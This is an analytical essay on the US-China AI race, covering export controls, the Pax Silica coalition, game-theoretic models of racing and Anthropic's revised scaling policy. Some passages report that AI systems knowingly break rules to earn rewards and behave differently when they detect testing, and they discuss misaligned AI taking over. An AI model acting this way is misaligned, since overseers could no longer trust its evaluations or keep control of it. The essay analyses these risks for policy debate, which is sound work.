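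Supporters of the data-centre deals instead treated the Gulf states as partners whose loyalty was worth having, without claiming that they were democracies. CNAS (2025) recommended continuing to build secure data centres with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop either from overtaking the United States in computing power. Trump administration officials argued that if America refused to sell, the Gulf states would turn to Huawei.

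The US government has built its main AI coalition on the same basis. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other inputs to AI. The first signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and the total had reached 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Qatar, the UAE and Kazakhstan among the members. Jacob Helberg, the American official responsible, described the group as a "coalition of capabilities". eWeek's *Qatar, UAE Join US Tech Supply Chain Initiative* explains that membership depends on what a country can contribute, such as raw materials, factories or data centres. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) counts the membership of both Israel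 and Qatar as a diplomatic achievement.

Democracies have often won with undemocratic partners. The best-known entente, which fought Germany in 1914, joined Britain and France with tsarist Russia. The regime claim depends on who controls the AI. If American companies own the chips and hold the model weights, the important decisions stay in a democracy, and the Gulf states are suppliers and customers. If the Gulf governments gain a say over frontier models, or use them to police their own people, the coalition will strengthen the kind of rule it was supposed to contain. Carter and Carter's findings make this a serious worry, since American equipment might well increase repression in autocracies just as Huawei's did.

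Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) suggested a stricter test than economic usefulness. The coalition would begin with democracies, then admit countries less like them that met its standards, including rejecting AI-powered repression and adopting safeguards for civil liberties. The test is based on how a government uses AI rather than how it gained power, so an autocracy could in theory pass. But an autocrat who accepted real limits on surveillance would give up one of the technology's main attractions. The coalition would also face pressure to overlook violations by any member whose electricity or money it needed.

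### How American policy compares

President Biden's last attempt to control chip exports came fairly close to a coalition of democracies. His "AI diffusion rule", published in January 2025, divided the world into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Eighteen close allies, all democracies, faced almost no restrictions. But the middle group, which faced limits on how many advanced chips it could buy, included democracies such as India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland as well as the Gulf monarchies. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, in the same week as the Gulf deals.

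The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, overlapped with the entente in several places. It called for stricter enforcement of export controls and for selling complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies. Anthropic praised these exports in its May 2026 paper because they would deny Chinese companies customers abroad. A month later Amodei complained that people were treating AI as an instrument of trade policy, meant to spread the American "technology stack" around the world. He thought a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. On that view, which governments get the technology matters much more than market share.

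The clearest departure from the entente is the sale of chips to China. In April 2025 the administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. It reversed the decision in July, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December Trump also allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, in return for 25% of the revenue. New rules in January 2026 capped H200 shipments to China at half the volume sold in the United States, and Nvidia's newest chips remained banned.

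Officials defended the chip sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Amodei compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The officials' argument would make sense in a long commercial contest, where a supplier benefits from its customers' habits. It makes much less sense if AI will soon improve itself, because China could use the chips to build better AI and would then need American products less.

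| Amodei's coalition | American policy, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|
| Denies advanced chips to adversaries | Bans the newest chips but allows some H200 sales to China |
| Shares chips among trusted members | Sells to allies and Gulf monarchies |
| Requires members to reject AI-powered repression | Admits countries to Pax Silica for their economic contribution |
| Coordinates rules on AI's dangers | Urges governments not to see AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" |
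| Helps developing countries share the benefits | Mainly promotes exports |

### What third countries would get

Amodei's 2024 essay describes the most generous incentive for countries to support the coalition. He hoped that about half of AI's health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. In his "dream scenario", developing economies would grow by 20% a year, and sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's present income per person in the same period. At that rate, income would rise from his starting figure of $2,000 to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's income is around $13,000, so the region would come close to it only after ten years, and only if the 20% is growth per person. Amodei stressed that none of this would happen by default. He did not say who would pay, or what a country could do if the coalition failed to deliver.

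The political conditions loosened somewhat. The 2024 proposal would have required countries to support the coalition's strategy to promote democracy, while Amodei's 2026 version would let each member keep full authority over its own affairs. But he still wanted life outside the coalition to become "less and less attractive". A poor country's decision to join would not be entirely free, because the members would be making the alternative worse.

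Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objected that developing countries appear in this plan only as recipients of benefits. Many have weak health systems and poor cyberdefences, so they would be among the worst affected by an engineered disease or a large cyberattack. He thought they should help write the safety standards. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, similarly complained that the rest of the world has little say in how companies and governments build, test and govern AI. O'Keefe anticipated part of this objection in 2024, when he wrote that the countries receiving benefits should lead in deciding what those benefits are.

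Third countries may also care whether a state is aggressive abroad, not just whether it is a democracy or an autocracy. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in Current Affairs, argues that it is better to ask about aggression, because a state's repression of its own people doesn't show that it threatens anyone else. A government that has suffered from American intervention might reasonably ask about the aggression of both superpowers. Still, how a regime treats people who cannot resist is some evidence of how it would treat foreigners who could not resist.

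Rich allies have doubts too. RAND's *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* supports limits on sales to China by ASML, the Dutch company that makes essential chipmaking machines, but warns that the limits reduce the revenue that funds ASML's research. Franklin (2026) thinks Trump's attempt to take over Greenland exposed a growing rift between Europe and the United States. An ally that joined a coalition would give up sales to China and depend on a country that had recently threatened to take territory from a fellow NATO member.

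In June 2026, two days after Amodei published his coalition proposal, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside", The National reported, so it included citizens of the closest allies. The department was concerned that the models could fall into the wrong hands. That concern may have been justified, but the order gave allies another reason to worry, because it meant they could lose access to the best AI overnight, with no vote in the decision.

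Less than two weeks later, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the EU had joined anyway. Governments may prefer an unreliable place in an American coalition to no place at all. They also have more choice than the entente proposal assumes. RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* notes that the American and Chinese action plans both promote open models, partly to gain influence abroad. A country that can download a good Chinese model has less reason to accept the coalition's conditions, unless the coalition's AI is much better.

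Ryan's other objection is that safety depends on inspecting dangerous laboratories in rival states too, because a disease designed with AI could spread to members and non-members alike. The IAEA and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty included rivals from the start. The treaty was unequal, since it let five states keep their nuclear weapons, but nearly every country eventually joined. Ryan acknowledges that inspection may be harder for biology and computing. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected it in 2001.

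Amodei would also like the whole world to join eventually, so he and Ryan disagree mainly about when rivals should be brought in. Ryan wants them to help design the rules from the beginning, while Amodei wants democracies to agree among themselves first and then negotiate from strength. Amodei's approach could produce useful rules sooner, but they would apply only to the democracies until China accepted them.

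## The objection that the claim justifies racing and hides misalignment, 2024–2026

Aschenbrenner's American project and Amodei's coalition of democracies both depend on the winner being able to control its AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist whose group at MIT works on AI safety, disputed this assumption in *The Hopium Wars*, his October 2024 reply to Amodei. He predicted that if the United States raced China to AGI, "the only winners will be machines". If he is right, the claim that the winner's regime matters is dangerous, because it gives governments a reason to hurry and focuses them on which state will win when most likely no state will.

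### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Tegmark called the race to AGI a "suicide race", meaning one that ends in disaster for both sides no matter who wins. In an arms race, by contrast, the winner ends up better off than its rival. He thought the race to AGI was suicidal because people were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. His argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, as long as it arrives before a way of controlling it.

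Tegmark expected this partly because most of the work that companies call alignment trains a model not to say harmful things, which may not change its goals. He compared this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other tools, and thought research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for keeping control of AGI. He didn't believe companies had secret plans, because even a company that lost the race would want the winner to keep control of its AGI, and so would have good reason to share any plan it had.

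Two years later, Rendall and colleagues still thought the problem was unsolved. They cited investigations from 2026 as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to earn rewards. They also reported that the most advanced models can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result, which makes good test results less reassuring. But they were less certain than Tegmark about what will happen. They mentioned a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, which suggests that experts were divided. If the winner has a reasonable chance of keeping control of its AI, who wins the race matters, even though racing remains a gamble.

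Tegmark wanted governments to go "full steam ahead" with what he called tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and use to achieve specific goals. He thought it could provide nearly everything people wanted from AI, including new medicines, safer cars and better weapons. Each country would set safety standards for it, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Regulators require a jet engine to have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour of use, and an AGI company would have to give a similar numerical guarantee that it could keep control. Until it could give one, the law would forbid it to release AGI. The rules would also cover development because the danger is so great.

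Tegmark expected the United States and China to adopt safety standards for AI out of self-interest, without a treaty first, just as each tests aircraft for its own benefit. The comparison with aircraft and drugs is imperfect because no country fears that a rival with laxer drug rules will conquer it. A government that thought AGI was controllable and would give it a decisive advantage would be tempted to set an easy standard. Tegmark's plan therefore works best if both governments already share his view of the danger. Regulators would also have to measure whether people can control a system, which is difficult if the system behaves better during tests than in use.

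### The trap in the case for racing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accepted two assumptions that people use to justify racing and argued that, if both are true, a race is extremely dangerous. The first is that superintelligence would give whichever state built it first a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival above everything else. The paper reached this conclusion without estimating how hard superintelligence would be to control.

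One danger is war. A government that believed both assumptions would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the rival's data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman considered three ways the United States might race without provoking a Chinese attack. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to. The United States might hide its project, but the project's size, electricity use and researchers' activities would probably reveal it. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side would have time for precautions.

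Espionage further weakens the case for racing. Racing gains the United States little if China can steal American research, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. They expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with another nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. They think the risk would increase if one side's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. They also worry about Taiwan, which China already claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

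The other danger is losing control of the AI, which would be a catastrophe because a system that could defeat every foreign army could presumably defeat its owner's too. Katzke and Futerman also thought a decisive advantage would make losing control more likely, because a state could get far enough ahead only if AI improved extremely fast. Otherwise rivals would have time to copy it or interfere. But fast improvement would also give engineers little time to replace methods of control that had stopped working. Alexander had made a similar argument in 2023 about a hard takeoff. Both arguments have the same weakness, which is that AI might improve at some speed in between.

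### Would both sides prefer to stop?

Supporters of racing often say it is inevitable because each side does better by racing whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman thought the dangers changed the game into a "trust dilemma", in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrated it with these numbers, with A's result first:

| | B holds back | B races |
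|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it should race too. A's decision therefore depends on how much it trusts B, meaning the probability *p* it assigns to B holding back. On average, holding back is worth 10*p* to A, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%.

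This is why Katzke and Futerman thought an agreement could work even if inspectors sometimes missed violations. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and they expected governments to be able to tell it apart from ordinary commercial AI. But the 11% figure depends on how much better mutual restraint is than a race. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, A would need to be more than 50% confident in B. A government that doubts AI could escape control would probably choose 3. Telling the two kinds of project apart may also be hard, since companies could use the same data centres for both.

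Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then revise the payoffs so that the choice between racing and restraint is much closer. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because being first may not bring dominance. If its rival holds back, a state now gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never the worse choice, so these payoffs alone don't show that a state should hold back.

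Their case for restraint also relies on a state's ability to influence its rival. They think holding back would make the rival less likely to race, and that treaties, inspections and sanctions could make it less likely still. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival would race regardless. They also acknowledge leaving out how much worse extinction might be than a rival's dominance. Including it would make a mutual race look worse, but a rival racing alone could also lose control of its AI.

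Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also considered a 2025 deterrence proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in which states would threaten to sabotage any project that got too close to superintelligence. They thought this might gain time, but saw two problems. If AI companies' defences became good enough to stop hackers and saboteurs, states could carry out the threat only with missiles. Better algorithms would also eventually let a state build superintelligence without a data centre large enough to be an obvious target.

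### What alignment would not solve

Solving alignment during the race would directly prevent only one of the five ways Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list that AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. That one is a takeover by misaligned AI. The others are the misuse of AI that does obey, a war to stop a rival from getting AI, a series of disruptions that causes society to collapse, and the gradual handover of decisions to machines. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and stronger institutions, and faster computers don't speed up legislative deliberation much.

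They also argue that racing undermines alignment research. Much of this research is meant to detect when a model is becoming dangerous, which is useful only if the model's developers are then willing to stop. If racing doubled the speed of progress, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaced it.

Supporters of racing reply that slowing down AI would also slow down safety research. Researchers learn most from advanced models, because methods that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones, and advanced models can do some of the research themselves. This is a good reason not to stop all progress years before the dangerous stage, but a weaker reason to hurry through that stage, when models would already be advanced enough to study and to help with the research.

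### A break-even calculation

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government might convince itself to race. The government thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't build one, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. It therefore builds one, because it prefers a 10% chance of the worst outcome to a 20% chance.

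This makes some sense for a state that cares only about its own survival, but much less for humanity, which would survive a Chinese victory and might not survive a loss of control. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere and thought it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

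To compare the two dangers, suppose that a democratic win is worth 1 if the winner controls its AI, an autocratic win is worth *v* if the winner controls its AI, and loss of control is worth 0. Suppose also that racing raises the chance that a democracy is first from 60% to 90%, and the chance of losing control from 10% to 30%, whoever is first. All these numbers are invented. They give the following chances:

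| | Without racing | With racing |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic win, AI under control | 54% | 63% |
| Autocratic win, AI under control | 36% | 7% |
| Loss of control | 10% | 30% |

The 54%, for example, is 60% of the 90% of cases in which someone stays in control. Racing makes a democratic win 9 percentage points more likely, which adds 0.09 to the expected value. It makes an autocratic win 29 points less likely, which subtracts 0.29*v*. Racing is therefore better only if *v* is below 0.09/0.29, or about 0.31.

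Most of the autocratic wins that racing prevents become losses of control. Racing is worth it in this example only if an autocratic win would be worth less than about a third as much as a democratic one, on a scale where losing control is worth nothing. The answer changes a great deal with the estimates:

| | Chance a democracy is first | Chance of losing control | Racing is better if *v* is below |
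|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% → 90% | 10% → 30% | 0.31 |
| Racing adds less danger | 60% → 90% | 10% → 20% | 0.64 |
| Racing adds more danger | 60% → 90% | 10% → 40% | 0 |
| AI is dangerous even without racing | 60% → 90% | 25% → 30% | 0.78 |
| Racing helps less | 60% → 75% | 10% → 30% | −0.08 |
| The democracy is already well ahead | 80% → 90% | 10% → 30% | −0.82 |
| The democracy starts behind | 40% → 90% | 10% → 30% | 0.57 |

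A negative number means that racing is worth it only for someone who thinks an autocratic win would be worse than losing control. That belief isn't absurd, since a permanent dictatorship could torture people forever, but it is much stronger than the belief that democracy is better. The table also shows that a comfortable lead weakens the case for racing, because a democracy that will probably win anyway has little to gain from taking more risk.

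This helps explain why people with different estimates often fail to answer each other's arguments. Someone who describes Chinese surveillance and prison camps is arguing that *v* is low, while someone who describes AI systems that deceive their makers is arguing that the chance of losing control is high. Each may be right without giving the other a reason to change sides. In the original example, a person who puts *v* at 0 should support racing until it raises the chance of losing control to 40%. That limit falls to about 24% if *v* is 0.5 and about 16% if it is 0.8.

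A reader who replied to Tegmark's essay suspected that Tegmark and Amodei disagreed in a similar way. The reader put Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5–25%, and guessed that Amodei thought permanent authoritarianism was 50–75% likely if nobody acted to prevent it. Racing would look much more reasonable under those estimates than under Tegmark's.

The calculation hardly fits Tegmark's own view that losing control is almost certain whoever builds AGI. If that is right, both choices are worth close to 0, and the only good option is for nobody to build it yet, which the calculation leaves out. The calculation also leaves out war, which would count against racing, and assumes that democracies and autocracies are equally likely to lose control of AI they build under the same conditions.

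### Using a lead for safety

Aschenbrenner replied that a larger lead would give the United States time to make its AI safe. If he is right, the calculation's assumption that racing adds danger is wrong. If the chance of losing control had stayed at 10%, racing would have been better for anyone who put *v* below 1, meaning anyone who prefers a democratic win at all.

Rendall and colleagues think too many things would have to go right for this plan to work. China would have to let the United States pull ahead without attacking, and then either accept American terms or lose a conflict that did no more harm than Americans could bear. The American government would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety. They point out that the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

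The United States would also have to protect its lead from theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that AI companies had generally reached only the second or third of five levels of security, and that only the fifth would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. If China stole a model just before the United States paused to make it safe, the pause would give China time to overtake the United States.

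### What safety rules would cost

A government might not have to choose between safety and staying ahead. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander argued that the safety laws people were proposing would barely slow American companies. The bills he looked at in California and New York, and a proposed federal law, would require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass deaths, and tell the government about any that could.

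Alexander estimated that the tests might cost OpenAI $25 million, compared with $25–75 billion to train GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delays would raise the total to about 1% of training costs. He thought the next round of proposals, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips, might add another 1%. The United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, so the rules would reduce its advantage to about 9.8 times.

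He equated a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. On that scale, the rules would shorten the US lead by three to six days. Even if he had underestimated and the rules added 10% to the cost of training, they would shorten it by only two weeks to a month.

Export controls matter far more than safety laws. Alexander cited a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips. The ratio would fall to 10 times with smuggling at the usual rate, and to about twice if China could buy advanced American chips. He accused people who opposed safety laws but supported chip sales, including the White House adviser David Sacks, of not taking their own arguments about China seriously.

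He also thought safety rules might help the United States compete. California's law makes companies report how they protect their models from theft, and tracking chips would make smuggling harder. If America took safety seriously, Chinese officials who wanted to do the same might find it easier to persuade their colleagues.

This is a convincing answer to people who say that any safety law would hand the future to China. It applies less well to the measures that Tegmark wants. If a rule kept a finished model off the market for six months, its developer could not shorten the delay with more computing power. Rules that barely slow development may be enough if alignment is easy, but if it is very hard, they would do little to prevent loss of control, and the measures that would help could use up the whole lead. Alexander recognised that stronger rules might one day slow America substantially,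 but said that most people who wanted to pause AI wanted China to pause as well.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

A different reply to Tegmark is that if careful developers stop, less careful ones will decide what happens. Suppose that an autocracy would have a 30% chance of losing control of its AI whatever the democracy did, while a democracy that didn't race would still have only a 10% chance. Holding back would then be riskier, and the value of *v* below which racing is better would rise from 0.31 to 0.43.

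Anthropic applied the same reasoning to companies. Its first safety policy, in 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the precautions each would need. The company said this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its precautions fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It argued that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

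Holden Karnofsky, who in 2021 had warned against focusing too much on competition, now worked at Anthropic and led the policy's rewrite. He defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well become powerful enough within two years to require protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky didn't think the company could provide this without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much in some other way. He thought that would be a mistake unless other developers did the same.

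Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone else to stop. He expected a long period in which a company could show neither that its AI was safe nor that it was dangerous. Anthropic had already faced this problem with chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025 it added protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping people make such weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thought that if a company paused under these conditions, people would mostly think it was crying wolf. He accepted that a pause might someday be the best way to raise the alarm, but didn't want to promise one in advance.

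The argument is strong for a single company, because its competitors can carry on, but weaker for a country. The US government could require every American company to take the same precautions, so none would fall behind another by obeying. The remaining competition would be with China, whose best models are some months behind. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Karnofsky's argument is therefore also a reason for regulation. They think that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should be campaigning harder for stronger laws.

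Williams and Freund also found that the old promise was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its precautions if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to reach the same level of capability. They had always doubted that the company would pause, and thought it better for Anthropic to admit this than to keep a promise it would probably break. But they worried that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

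Companies have spent some of their time and money on safety. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's old policy made the company much better at stopping people from tricking its models into helping with weapons. The new policy kept those protections and added regular public reports on risk. By contrast, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on controlling superintelligence, but reportedly never provided it, and disbanded the team in 2024. Even Anthropic's efforts are far smaller than the six-month stop that Aschenbrenner imagined.

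In February 2026, Anthropic still promised to delay development in two circumstances. The first was if it had strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly powerful model had good safety measures and its own were worse. The second was if it had a model that could do, or greatly speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers, and "clear evidence" that no competitor would soon have one. In the second case, it would delay for as long as necessary to contain the risk, but only while it believed it had a significant lead. This is close to what Aschenbrenner hoped a country would do. But Anthropic's competitors include other American companies, so an American lead over China would not be enough to trigger this second promise.

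## Whether talk of a race creates the race, 2018–2026

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because it expected its competitors to carry on. If every company and government expects the others to carry on, they may all do so, even if each would have been willing to stop. Some critics think years of talk about a race between the United States and China have encouraged such expectations and are helping to start that race.

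Talk of a race could create one in three steps. First, American officials and executives say that China is racing to AGI and that the United States must win. Chinese leaders then conclude that the United States wants a decisive advantage over them, so they spend more on AGI and become more secretive about it. Finally, Americans point to the Chinese effort as proof that they were right.

Katzke and Futerman's "trust dilemma" shows how talk alone could start a race. With their payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. Suppose Chinese leaders put that chance at 20%. Holding back is then worth 2 to them on average, and racing is worth 1.2. If American speeches lower their estimate to 5%, holding back is worth 0.5 and racing 1.05, so they race, although nothing else has changed. In a prisoner's dilemma the speeches would make no difference, because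 both sides would race anyway, so the worry that talk creates the race makes sense only if restraint was already possible.

The United States and China were rivals before anyone talked about an AI race, and ordinary rivalry could produce the same behaviour. Good evidence that the talk created the race would be a Chinese AGI programme that began after the American talk did, and Chinese leaders privately citing that talk as their reason. They would also have to be responding to the talk itself, and not to chip controls or the money to be made from AI. Outsiders can't see the Chinese government's deliberations, so they rely mostly on its public plans, spending and statements.

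### The 2018 warning

The idea that talk of an AI race could create one is nearly as old as the American alarm about Chinese AI. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished three dangers in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. First, describing AI as a race, even if nobody is seriously racing, can discourage cooperation and careful debate, and can provoke a real race. Second, competitors in an actual race may neglect safety or come into conflict. Third, the winner could gain too much power.

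Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, wrote that the rhetoric of an AI race reflected "real shifts in strategy", including companies' competition for a small pool of talented researchers and China's announcement of its national ambitions. They hoped researchers could find other ways of describing AI that would encourage countries to work together.

### Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

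Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. In 2023 the political scientist Nathan Sears examined ten issues that people had securitised as threats to all of humanity, from the atomic bomb to the loss of biodiversity. Each time, people disagreed about whose survival was at stake. Some wanted states to restrain themselves for everyone's sake, while others wanted their own nation to be stronger than its rivals. Sears found that efforts to deal with the common danger tended to fail when the second group prevailed. After 1945, for example, the great powers discussed international control of atomic energy, but came to fear losing an arms race more than they feared the bomb.

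Critics have used Sears's distinction against Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The essays mention "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Aschenbrenner uses "existential" seven times, but he clearly means AI's danger to the human species only once. The critics think he was helping to create the contest he claimed to describe, since officials who believed him would act as though it had begun. They also doubt his hope that a government could slow down later, because officials who believe that national survival depends on being first will find it hard to argue for a six-month stop.

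The second criticism is stronger than the word counts, which are a crude way to judge an author who also wrote at length about controlling superintelligence. Sears's cases also don't establish that nationalist language causes cooperation to fail. The United States and the Soviet Union had many reasons to distrust each other in 1946, and this distrust may explain both the nationalist language and the failure to control the bomb. Countries did cooperate to protect the ozone layer, but no country could have gained military dominance by releasing more of the gases that damage it.

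### Who spread the story

The most detailed account of how the race narrative spread is *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Their research is the basis of Transformer's investigation of Silicon Valley lobbying, which gives many examples of companies using China to argue for something they wanted:

| Who | Claim about China | What they wanted |
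|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, 2017 | It had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in public money for OpenAI |
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2018 | Restrictions would put American companies behind Chinese ones | Room to innovate in areas such as facial recognition |
| Alexandr Wang of Scale AI | It spent three times as much on AI as the United States | More military use of AI |
| A website funded by Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | A California safety bill would let it take the lead | Defeat of the bill |
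| OpenAI, 2025 | "Autocratic, authoritarian AI" might prevail | Faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules |

Altman made his claim to American intelligence officials, one of whom later concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's 2025 submission to the Trump administration mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) found that industry witnesses also frequently used "AI nationalism" in the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024.

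Companies also used talk of a race to support opposite policies. Anthropic warned about China to argue for tighter export controls, while Nvidia argued that America "wins" by selling its technology to the world. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

Most of the executives who repeated the claim that China is racing had something to gain from it, so their number is poor evidence that it is true. This doesn't prove that China isn't racing, since a company can also profit from a true claim. Some officials and researchers seem to have believed it for other reasons. After ChatGPT appeared, members of the Biden administration worried that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever got it first would dominate permanently. Transformer discloses that its main funder,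 then called Open Philanthropy, also supported two of the think tanks that influenced the administration's policy.

### Giving up regulation to win

Talk of a race can do harm even if China never responds, by persuading Americans to give up safety rules. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Abiri argues that it makes sense only if a country that deregulates gains a lasting lead, regulation slows innovation a great deal, and going faster without safeguards makes the country safer overall.

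He rejects all three. On the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. On the second, he argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. On the third, he expects deregulation to leave a country more exposed to cyberattacks, engineered diseases and, eventually, AI that nobody can control. If rivals all reason the same way, each gives up its safeguards and none gains a lasting advantage.

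Later evidence has weakened the first argument the most. Recent estimates of the American lead range up to nine months, and some harder tests show a much wider gap than the one Abiri cites. But a lead of that size supports deregulation only if the rules would use up much of it, and Scott Alexander calculated that the laws people were proposing would delay the United States by days or weeks.

Politicians used competition with China to argue against regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", and not to burden developers with European-style rules. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Talk of a race was not enough to save the ban, although such talk may have made weaker forms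 of deregulation easier to defend. It is hard to know how much of President Trump's deregulation would have happened anyway, since his party often opposes business regulation for reasons unrelated to China.

Abiri sees a similar pattern in Beijing. In July 2023 the Chinese government dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, and observers thought it wanted to help the industry. But it gave up only some of its regulation, keeping its security assessments and its requirement that AI follow "core socialist values". Abiri also acknowledges that his evidence about China is more circumstantial, because the government doesn't make policy in public.

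### What race talk does to public opinion

Researchers have tested race language directly, but not often. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 and randomly assigned some to read one of three short news articles. The first urged the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the danger that an arms race would lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave a similar warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

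The nationalist article changed opinions very little. The Musk article reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%, while the Hawking article had no clear effect. This suggests that warnings about a race can sometimes be more persuasive than calls to win it. But the researchers had first told everyone, including people who read no article, that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning". The nationalist article may have had little effect because its readers had already heard its main idea. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if nobody mentioned a race.

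Two other surveys found larger shifts when people thought about a foreign rival:

| Survey | Position | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| America's New Majority Project | Limit rapid AI development | 66% | 50% |
| America's New Majority Project | Develop AI as quickly as possible | 19% | 33% |
| Vigers and Lall | Build AI-enabled autonomous weapons | 39% | 53% |

America's New Majority Project, an advocacy group, asked people about AI policy, raised the threat of Chinese leadership, and then asked again. People may have changed their answers partly because they could guess what the pollsters were looking for, and the group's summary gives neither a date nor a sample size. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, reported a Gallup survey that asked Americans whether they would support building AI weapons if other countries built them first. Their answers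 illustrate, on a small scale, how one side in a race responds to what it thinks the other is doing, though the question was about weapons, not safety rules.

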